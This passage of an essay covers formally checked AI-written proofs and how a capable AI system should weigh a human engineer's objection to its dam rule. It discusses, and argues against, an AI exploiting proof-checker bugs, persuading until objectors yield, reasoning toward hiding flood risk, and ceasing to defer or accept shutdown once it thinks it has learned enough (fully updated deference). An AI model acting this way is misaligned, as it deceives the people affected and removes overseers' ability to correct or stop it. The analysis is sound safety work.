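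That skeleton covers only the last part of the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. It starts from an intermediate statement, "3.11.5", that doesn't appear in the original papers. Lean can confirm that the corollary follows from such a statement, but not that the statement is true or that it expresses what the papers mean. Mochizuki writes that the next stage, the proof of Theorem 3.11, is the one of real interest. Until both stages are public, critics could redirect their objection to whatever the code assumes. The dispute has also hurt people with no part in it. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* describes mathematicians trying to stop the dispute from overshadowing anabelian geometry.

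### What a true conclusion does for a disputed argument

On December 7, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, working with Claude, had proved the abc conjecture and many other famous results. According to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026), he had so far released only Lean statements of the theorems, with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, in place of each proof. He said the proofs would be out soon.

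Those proofs would settle the conjecture but do little to resolve the dispute over Mochizuki's argument, because an invalid argument can have a true conclusion, as Newton's did in the dice problem.

A proof of abc by another route doesn't show whether Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11, and it is only weak evidence that Mochizuki's argument is valid. Most number theorists already expected abc to be true. Suppose they would have given it a 95% chance even if his argument were invalid. If the argument is valid, abc is certainly true, so learning that abc is true has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, in favor of the argument. That raises a 5% chance that the argument is valid to about 5.2%. A disproof of abc would have been decisive, as Simpson's counterexample was.

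Mizan Khan, in a comment on Woit's post, recalls that Kurt Heegner published a proof in 1952 that number theorists accepted only in the late 1960s. Heegner had answered a question that goes back to Gauss, about which of certain number systems allow only one way of factoring a number into primes. Experts thought the proof had a gap. Alan Baker and Harold Stark then each proved the theorem by other means, but this did not show that Heegner's reasoning was sound. Bryan Birch, Stark and others went back to the 1952 paper, examined the supposed gap, and found that the proof was essentially correct. Heegner died before the experts withdrew their objection, which had lasted about fifteen years.

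### A proof that no person has followed

Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that a new proof of a major theorem usually takes months to check. The Riemann proof took a day to check. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that there was no paper to read, only a four-page note and the Lean code.

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking, and it accepts a step only if one of a fixed list of rules permits it. Checking a step doesn't require knowing where the argument is going, so a longer proof only takes more time to check.

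In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain that the proof was right but could not verify all of it. Their doubt was not about any particular step, so further explanation was unlikely to remove it. Hales and a large team removed it with a formal proof that a computer could check, which they completed in 2014.

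Scholze has used Lean in the same way. In December 2020 he publicly asked for a formal check of one of his own proofs. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that he was not entirely sure of the proof, and that Johan Commelin, who took on the work, worried that other mathematicians would see little value in the result because they already trusted Scholze. Voevodsky's reputation had similarly protected a false theorem.

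A reader's failure to follow the Riemann proof is not evidence against it, because readers would give up on a sound proof of that length just as surely as on a flawed one. The kernel's verdict is very strong evidence either way, because the kernel accepts a sound proof and should reject one with even a single invalid step.

### Objections that could still matter

Someone can still reasonably object that a formal proof may prove the wrong statement, assume too much, or exploit a fault in the checker.

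Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives two lines of Lean that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement but would reject any proof of it. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it. In October OpenAI released 290 theorems together with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

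Ruling this out is far harder in some cases than in others. Mathematicians had vetted Lean's version of the Riemann hypothesis long before the proof appeared, and the Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that version. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions. For the classification of finite simple groups, which an AI system has proved in Lean, the relevant definitions run to about 5,600 lines, and the Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

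The second ground is easier to examine, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem uses. The list would show if an author had added the desired result as an axiom or used "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran this check and found only the three axioms that ordinary Lean mathematics uses. Rejecting any of them would also mean rejecting a great deal of other mathematics.

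The checker itself was a concern in 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a brief spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers after AI models became good at finding them. Some people wondered whether an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of finding a proof, although Breitner has not seen one try this unasked. The usual defence is to run several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share a bug. That doesn't help if the fault is in Lean's logic, which they all use. Breitner therefore built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. Con-leche and a second verified checker both accepted the Riemann proof.

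Each of these objections would give other people something specific to check, whether a line in the statement, an extra axiom or a bug. The objector could raise any of them without understanding why the Riemann hypothesis is true.

### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object on different grounds. They argue that a proof must be something mathematicians can grasp and share. They think proof is special because it lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle they can check every step themselves. They admit that ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, but think mathematicians can repair these because they understand the ideas.

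The Lean proof deals fairly well with the part of this objection that concerns trust. Rubinstein has published the scripts, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the checkers instead of taking the word of Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. They still have to trust software, but mathematicians already trust colleagues whose work they haven't checked, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge, and those colleagues are probably less reliable than several independent checkers.

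The rest of the objection, like the Association for Human Mathematics' complaint about clarity, remains even when every check succeeds. After the simulation, Erdős knew that switching wins but not why, and he was right to feel that he was missing something. The same is true of mathematicians who know that the Riemann hypothesis holds but have learned no new idea from the proof. Whether to call the code a proof is partly a choice about words, so De Toffoli and Duede could be right about that and the theorem would be just as certain.

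Only an explanation can satisfy people who want to understand the proof, and mathematicians are working on one. On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines. At the rate of 17 million lines to 60,000 pages, it would fill about 270 pages, although a page of Lean may take days to understand. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of AI systems. The guide's November 22 draft still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove, so a reader may be unable to follow the proof because the guide is incomplete.

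### Why most disputes have no checker

A proof checker can end a dispute only if both sides accept an exact statement of the question and a list of permitted assumptions, and someone writes out the whole argument formally. Mathematicians spent years building the definitions needed to state the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. In the abc dispute, both sides agree on what the conjecture means, but nobody has written out a complete formal argument.

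Outside mathematics, people usually argue about which assumptions to permit. At the dam, Lean could certify that the reservoir never overflows under the new rule if storms arrive and gates open as the model assumes. If driftwood blocks the second gate, the town floods even though the theorem is still true. Nobody can derive from axioms how long it takes to clear a gate, or how many wet cellars are acceptable to avoid one night of deadly flooding.

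The board could run the new rule for a trial period, which would be closer to Vázsonyi's simulation. But Vázsonyi could simulate hundreds of games in a few minutes, while the board would get only one winter of data a year. Suppose the system estimates that the town will flood once in 200 years on average, and the engineer thinks it will be once in 100. Ten winters without a flood are 95% likely if the system is right and 90% likely if she is, so a decade without a flood would be only weak evidence against her objection, with a likelihood ratio of 0.95 for her estimate relative to the system's.

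## What the stronger reasoner should do when the objection remains

The board would learn little from ten winters about who is right, so the system has to decide how to respond to the engineer's objection without waiting for floods. It can revise its estimate, look for a mistake, recommend a delay or proceed. According to a well-known theorem about disagreement, the two would not still disagree if both reasoned perfectly.

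### Why perfect reasoners cannot knowingly disagree

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people must give an event the same probability if they have a *common prior* and their current probabilities for the event are *common knowledge*. A common prior means that they would have given everything the same probability before either of them learned anything. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. People who trust each other can make their probabilities common knowledge by announcing them. They don't need to have seen the same evidence, or even know what sort of evidence the other has.

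A card game adapted from Aumann's example shows how this works. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Ben estimate the chance that it is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Ben learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Ann says 1/2 and Ben, who can rule out the 4, says 1/3. Each could have worked out the other's estimate before hearing it, and they would still have disagreed.

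Announcing the numbers changes this. Ann learns from Ben's 1/3 that the card isn't the 4. She still says 1/2, because the card is low and could be the 1 or the 2. If it had been high, she would now know that it was the 3 and would have said zero. Ben learns from her unchanged answer that the card is low, and he moves to 1/2 as well. Ann's repetition was informative because she would have changed her answer if the card had been high. The engineer's repeated objection is informative for the same reason, to the extent that she would have dropped it if the rule were sound.

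The general proof starts with every possibility that their common knowledge leaves open. Ann's information sorts these possibilities into groups. Because her number is common knowledge, it must be the same in every group, so it is also the average over all of them. Ben's information sorts the same possibilities differently, but by the same reasoning his number must equal that average too.

Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson (quoted in Econlib 2015) describe another person's opinion as a powerful summary of everything that person knows. But the summary leaves out how much evidence the person has. In another of Aumann's examples, two people privately toss a coin whose bias they know nothing about. One gets three heads and a tail and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets a head and three tails and puts it at 1/3. They would have reported the same numbers if each had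 tossed only once and they had got a head and a tail respectively. Neither knows how seriously to take the other's figure, so they may have to exchange several revised figures before they agree.

### How long agreement would take

The conversation might take too long to be of any use. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, expected to prove that it sometimes would, and found the opposite. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, showed that two perfect reasoners with a common prior can bring their estimates within ε of each other, with probability 1 − δ, in about

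1/(δε²)

messages, however much each of them knows. Getting within ten percentage points nine times in ten takes roughly a thousand messages, each of which can be as short as two bits.

*The Communication Cost of Agreement*, an earlier talk by Aaronson (2004), explains the idea behind the proof using an imagined onlooker who hears only the messages and keeps their own estimate. While the two speakers are far apart, each message tends to move the onlooker's estimate up or down by about the size of the speakers' disagreement. An estimate that keeps moving this much soon gets close to 0 or 1, and by then the speakers must nearly agree.

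Working out what to say in each message is much harder. In Aaronson's procedure for reasoners with limited computing power, the time needed grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). For the same ten-point accuracy, the exponent is about a billion.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) assumes much less than perfect reasoning. It describes a doctor and a predictive model that take turns estimating a patient's risk. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor can see how this one reacts to touch. Each only has to be *calibrated*, so that what they call 70% likely happens about 70% of the time. This must also hold when the cases are grouped by what the other party had just said. For example, among the patients for whom the doctor says 70% right after the model has said 40%, about 70% should turn out to be ill.

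If both meet this condition over a long enough run of cases, they agree about as fast as Aaronson's perfect reasoners, and their final estimates are more accurate than either's first estimates. The gain in accuracy is larger when the conversation takes longer. They can also name only the treatment they think best, without giving numbers, and agreement then takes at most about 1/(εδ) rounds.

This result applies only partly to the dam, because it covers many cases rather than one and requires both parties to learn the outcome each time. The engineer and the system could calibrate their forecasts of tomorrow's inflow within a year or two, but the town floods too rarely for them to calibrate their forecasts of floods.

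The minutes of the meeting record only that the engineer still objects, but the system also needs to know how confident the engineer is. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) compares exchanging probabilities with exchanging only recommendations. In one example, Ann's first clue puts the chance that the answer is yes at 70%, and Ben's clue lowers it to 55%. If Ben reports 55%, Ann can add her remaining clue, which lowers the chance to 45%, and they correctly answer no. If he may say only "yes", he repeats what Ann has already said, so she learns nothing and they answer yes. With these figures, exchanging only recommendations leads to the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

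Shi and colleagues also gave AI models different views of the same maze and had them agree on a move. Asking the models for probabilities was often no better than asking for a move, because the probabilities can be overconfident or drift towards whatever the other model has just said. Correcting them using past results improved the decisions of every model tested. The system should therefore ask the engineer how likely she thinks a flaw is, and adjust her answer based on how her similar estimates have turned out.

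### What lasting disagreement shows about the parties

If two parties have exchanged their estimates at length and still disagree, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false. Aumann noted that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic bias. Aaronson lists other possible explanations, including dishonesty, mistrust, vagueness and the amount of computation required, but he mainly blames the assumption of a common prior. He points out that five-year-olds at Sunday school are not updating a shared prior over the possible religions. Cowen and Hanson, by contrast, question why you should trust your opinion if different genes would have given you the opposite one. Aaronson answers that understanding another person's perspective doesn't oblige you to adopt it.

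The theorem doesn't show which party is at fault, and a more capable reasoner can easily assume it is the other one. The system can test this assumption. If two perfect reasoners share a prior, neither can predict the direction in which the other will disagree. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. If both are perfect reasoners, Alice should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. In a real conversation, she would expect him to raise his estimate a little but stay well below hers.

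If the system can always predict that the engineer's next risk estimate will be higher than its own, one of them is not giving the other's opinion its proper weight. Their records can show which one. If mistakes turn up in 5% of the rules that the system called 99% safe, the system has been ignoring information.

Agreement would not guarantee that they were right, either. Suppose the rule is dangerous only if the simulation's assumption about the second gate is wrong. Only the engineer knows whether the gate jams in cold weather, and only the system knows what the simulation assumes. Each may reasonably put the chance of danger at 50%, so they agree at once, although one sentence from either would have let the other work out whether the rule was dangerous.

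*Collaborative Prediction* (2025) proves that perfect reasoners who reach agreement are at least as accurate as the best weighted sum of both sides' evidence. No weighted sum helps with the gate, because each fact matters only in combination with the other. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) finds that the benefit of agreeing on an action can shrink exponentially with the amount of communication a problem requires. The system should therefore ask the engineer for her facts as well as her estimate, even when her estimate matches its own.

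### The case for leaving the estimate alone

A system that reasons much better than the engineer will usually be right when they disagree. According to EA Forum, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people should defer to a superintelligence's beliefs whenever feasible, because those beliefs are more likely to be true than ours.

The rule is for people deciding whom to believe, and it doesn't imply that the superintelligence can ignore them. Suppose the system is wrong about one rule in 100 and the engineer about one in ten, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases, they disagree 108 times, and the system is wrong in 9 of those. Someone who always sides with the system will be right in 11 disagreements out of 12. But a disagreement raises the chance that the system is wrong from 1% to more than 8%, which is a good reason for it to check its work.

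The engineer also should not defer so completely that she stops using her own judgment. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that an AI system's output should count as one reason among others, not replace a person's own reasons. Lange is concerned with the person who defers, but complete deference would also be bad for the system, which could learn nothing from an engineer who agreed with flawed rules as readily as with sound ones.

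A better argument for leaving the estimate alone is that the objection was predictable. If the system expected her to object 95% of the time to a sound rule and 96% of the time to a flawed one, her objection has a likelihood ratio of about 1.01, so it is almost no evidence of a flaw, however strongly she puts it.

But a system already confident in its rule can predict her objection correctly just by knowing how she reacts to sound rules. Before it can say that the objection carries no information, it must also predict how she would react to a flawed rule. It should write down both predictions before it explains anything, because almost any reaction can seem expected afterwards. It also should not treat predicting an objection as answering it. If the system can foresee that she will mention driftwood, it can look up the gate times before the meeting.

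Current AI models often give way to objections that contain no information. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya et al., 2026) cites an earlier finding that models reversed about 46% of their answers when a user merely asked whether they were sure, and became less accurate as a result. The paper's own study put scripted challenges such as "That's completely false" to 14 models and collected 32,340 replies. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of its replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. Neither figure is good or bad in itself, because a model should abandon wrong answers.

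The models' politeness was a poor guide to whether they had changed their position. They validated the user in 85% of replies, for instance by praising or apologising, but kept their original claim in 65%. Of the replies that contained an apology, 59% kept the claim. An engineer told that she has raised an excellent point can't tell whether the estimate has changed. The system should tell her what it checked because of her objection, what it found, and what its estimate was before and after.

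### What the objector may know that the system doesn't

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain washed radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. The government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep there. Its scientists expected the contamination to fade quickly, so the restrictions were at first meant to last three weeks. The scientists were relying on how caesium behaves in clay soils, which bind it. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills, it kept passing into the grass, and restrictions on some farms lasted until 2012.

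The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the sheep farmers and found that the experts had made little use of the farmers' knowledge. In one trial, scientists spread a clay mineral on fenced plots to test whether it reduced the caesium in sheep grazing there. The farmers objected that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would spoil the results. The scientists ignored the objection and later abandoned the trial for much the same reason. The farmers could not have corrected the scientists' soil chemistry, and few could have followed a lecture on it, but their objection was still worth hearing because it rested on facts about sheep that didn't depend on the chemistry.

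People are also better authorities than the system on what they care about. Suppose that in a thousand years the old rule would produce ten shallow floods that wet cellars, and the new rule would produce four of these and one deep flood that drowns people. The new rule halves the number of floods, but anyone who thinks that a deep flood is worse than six shallow ones should prefer the old rule. The system can calculate this tradeoff, but only the people who live below the dam can say whether the deep flood is worse. If the engineer objects on these grounds, the system may have been pursuing the wrong goal.

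The board would do better to see both rules, with the number of deep and shallow floods under each, and choose openly. The system could instead average everyone's preferences and recommend the option that scores best, but Mirsky and colleagues warn that combining people's positions into one recommendation can conceal whose priorities prevailed.

An objector may also notice a mistake that all the system's own checks share. If the system has already fixed every kind of mistake it knows how to look for, any remaining flaw is of a kind it can't recognise, so another thousand reviews by copies of itself would find nothing whether or not the rule is sound. A far less capable engineer can be more useful than those copies if she makes different mistakes, just as an outsider saw a problem that Voevodsky and Kapranov had convinced each other wasn't there. How useful she is depends on her record of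 catching flaws the system can't recognise. If she has mostly caught errors that the system would have caught anyway, her overall record overstates her usefulness.

The same thought applies when a long argument reaches a conclusion that nearly everyone finds appalling. Suppose the system reasons in twenty steps that the town should not be told about the flood risk. If each step is 98% likely to be sound, the whole argument has only about a two-in-three chance of being sound. People's conviction that officials shouldn't hide deadly risks has survived a great deal of argument and experience. It could be mistaken, and millions of people holding it for the same reason don't provide millions of independent pieces of evidence. But an unnoticed error in one of the twenty steps is still the more likely explanation for the disagreement.

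### When the system thinks it has nothing left to learn

Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley has proposed building AI systems that are unsure what people want and treat people's behaviour as evidence about it. If someone reached for the off switch, such a system would infer that it had probably misjudged what they wanted and let them switch it off. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains an objection that Yudkowsky's institute calls the problem of *fully updated deference*. By its own standards, the system would do better to stay on, learn all it can from people's reactions, and only then act. After that it would have no reason to listen to people's objections, because it would already have accounted for any they could make.

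In the essay's example, people try to build a system that wants what they want, but it ends up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips in their favourite colour. While it doesn't know the colour, it has a reason to keep them around. Once it asks and learns that the colour is red, it has no further use for them.

Russell replied that this could happen only if the system began by giving zero probability to what people really want. He said a sensible system would spread its probability widely and keep asking permission wherever it was unsure. He added that a system whose picture of human values was only slightly wrong might still serve people far better than they could serve themselves. Yudkowsky answered that a system would stop listening once it no longer expected to find evidence that would settle its remaining doubts, even if it was still uncertain. He argued that any method people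 now know how to specify would leave the system badly wrong at that point. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute depends on whether a system could end up with a wrong picture of human values that nothing could correct.

In the dam example, suppose the system assumes that by "flood safety" people must mean either the number of floods or the hours that the water stands too high. The engineer's complaint about one terrible night fits neither meaning, so the system interprets it as a somewhat odd way of asking for fewer hours. It has updated correctly on the two meanings it considered, but further objections cannot lead it to a third, because it gave every other meaning a probability of zero, which no likelihood ratio can raise.

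The system can partly remedy this by reserving some probability for meanings it hasn't thought of. If it reserves 5%, and an objection like hers is six times as likely if people mean something else, her objection raises that 5% to 24%. The system should then ask her what she means. This helps while the system is still learning, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky, because a system that expects to learn nothing more from her answer won't ask.

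### Explanations reworked until nobody objects

The system also decides how to explain itself, and may keep rewriting an explanation until the engineer gives in. In the small-gap case, one explanation persuades her to accept only 20% of flawed rules, and her agreement lowers the chance of a flaw from 1% to 0.22%. Suppose the system may try ten versions, each as likely to persuade her as the first. She will accept practically every sound rule, but also about 89% of flawed ones. Her agreement then lowers the chance of a flaw only to about 0.9%, so it is almost no evidence that the rule is sound. An objection that survived all ten versions would be very strong evidence of a flaw, but she would still object to only about 11% of flawed rules.

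A system that learned from each attempt what she finds convincing would raise the false-persuasion rate faster than this. It could do so without intending to deceive her, just by trying to get rid of her objection, as the AI models did when researchers trained them to convince a judge.

Rewriting an unclear explanation is often right, so the board shouldn't forbid it. It could instead have the system judge each draft by whether readers can then predict new cases and spot planted errors, not by whether they agree. The system could try its drafts on other engineers and show this engineer only the final version. Mirsky and colleagues similarly recommend that designers measure success by whether people delegate, check and intervene when they should, rather than by whether they approve.

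This problem would remain even if the system were honest and wanted only to help. A very persuasive system could sincerely reach a mistaken view about what people owe to future generations, and argue for it so well that nobody was left to object. The risk is especially high in ethics because there is no independent record to check the answer against. If developers trained a system on philosophers' ratings of its arguments, they would be rewarding whatever philosophers find convincing, whether or not it is true. They could penalise the system whenever raters approved of an argument that was provably wrong, but that works only where someone can prove the error. The system might learn to be careful in those cases and merely persuasive in others.

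### A threshold for acting

An objection should change the system's recommendation only if it changes the risk enough to make a different action better. Suppose that keeping the old rule for one more winter, while an outside team reviews the new one, would lose the town some summer water, that adopting a flawed rule would do twenty times as much damage, and that the review would find any flaw. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance of a flaw is above one in twenty.

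The system starts at 1%. In the small-gap case, the engineer's surviving objection has a ratio of 8 and raises the chance to 7.5%, so the system should recommend the delay. In the large-gap case, the ratio of 1.06 raises it to 1.06%, so the system should not recommend a delay on the strength of her objection. In general, if p is the chance of a flaw beforehand and t is the threshold, an objection changes the decision when its ratio exceeds

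[t / (1 − t)] × [(1 − p) / p]

With p at 1% and t at 5%, an objection would need a likelihood ratio of about 5.2 to tip the decision. An objection with a ratio of 1.06 could tip it only if p were already between about 4.7% and 5%.

Each possible action has its own threshold. If opening the logbook is a thousandth as burdensome as the delay and would expose half of all flaws in time, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a flaw is above 0.01%. The system should therefore have opened it before the engineer said anything. It can still use her objection to decide which page to read.

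The system can bias every number in this rule in its own favour. It can claim that she probably didn't follow the explanation, which makes her objection look weak, or that its rules are almost never flawed. The second claim matters more. If 10% of the rules it rated 99% safe turned out to be flawed, the chance of a flaw was already above the threshold before she spoke, and the delay is worthwhile even if her objection counts for nothing. The board should set the threshold before the meeting and take the other figures from past cases, not from the system's account of them.

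### Reasons to heed dissent that is not evidence

Suppose everyone who could judge the rule were certain that it is safer, and the people living below the dam still refused it. Their refusal might be a reason not to go ahead, because they would bear the risk, but it would not make a flaw in the rule any more likely. Similarly, a doctor who is sure that an operation would help is not allowed to perform it on a competent patient who refuses, even though the refusal gives the doctor no reason to revise the diagnosis.

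Consent also has limits. The engineer cannot refuse on the town's behalf, and a few households cannot fairly deny everyone else water in a dry summer. Who has the right to decide doesn't depend on how often the objectors are right. The board may have the legal authority to reject the rule even if its members understand it less well than the engineer. The system may argue with them, but it shouldn't open the gates on its own schedule because it expects to be proved right.

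The distinction matters most once the system thinks it has learned all it can from people. If it obeys an order to stop only because the order might be evidence of a mistake, it will have no reason to obey when it is sure it hasn't made one. Its designers therefore have to give it another reason to stop, such as the board's right to make the decision.
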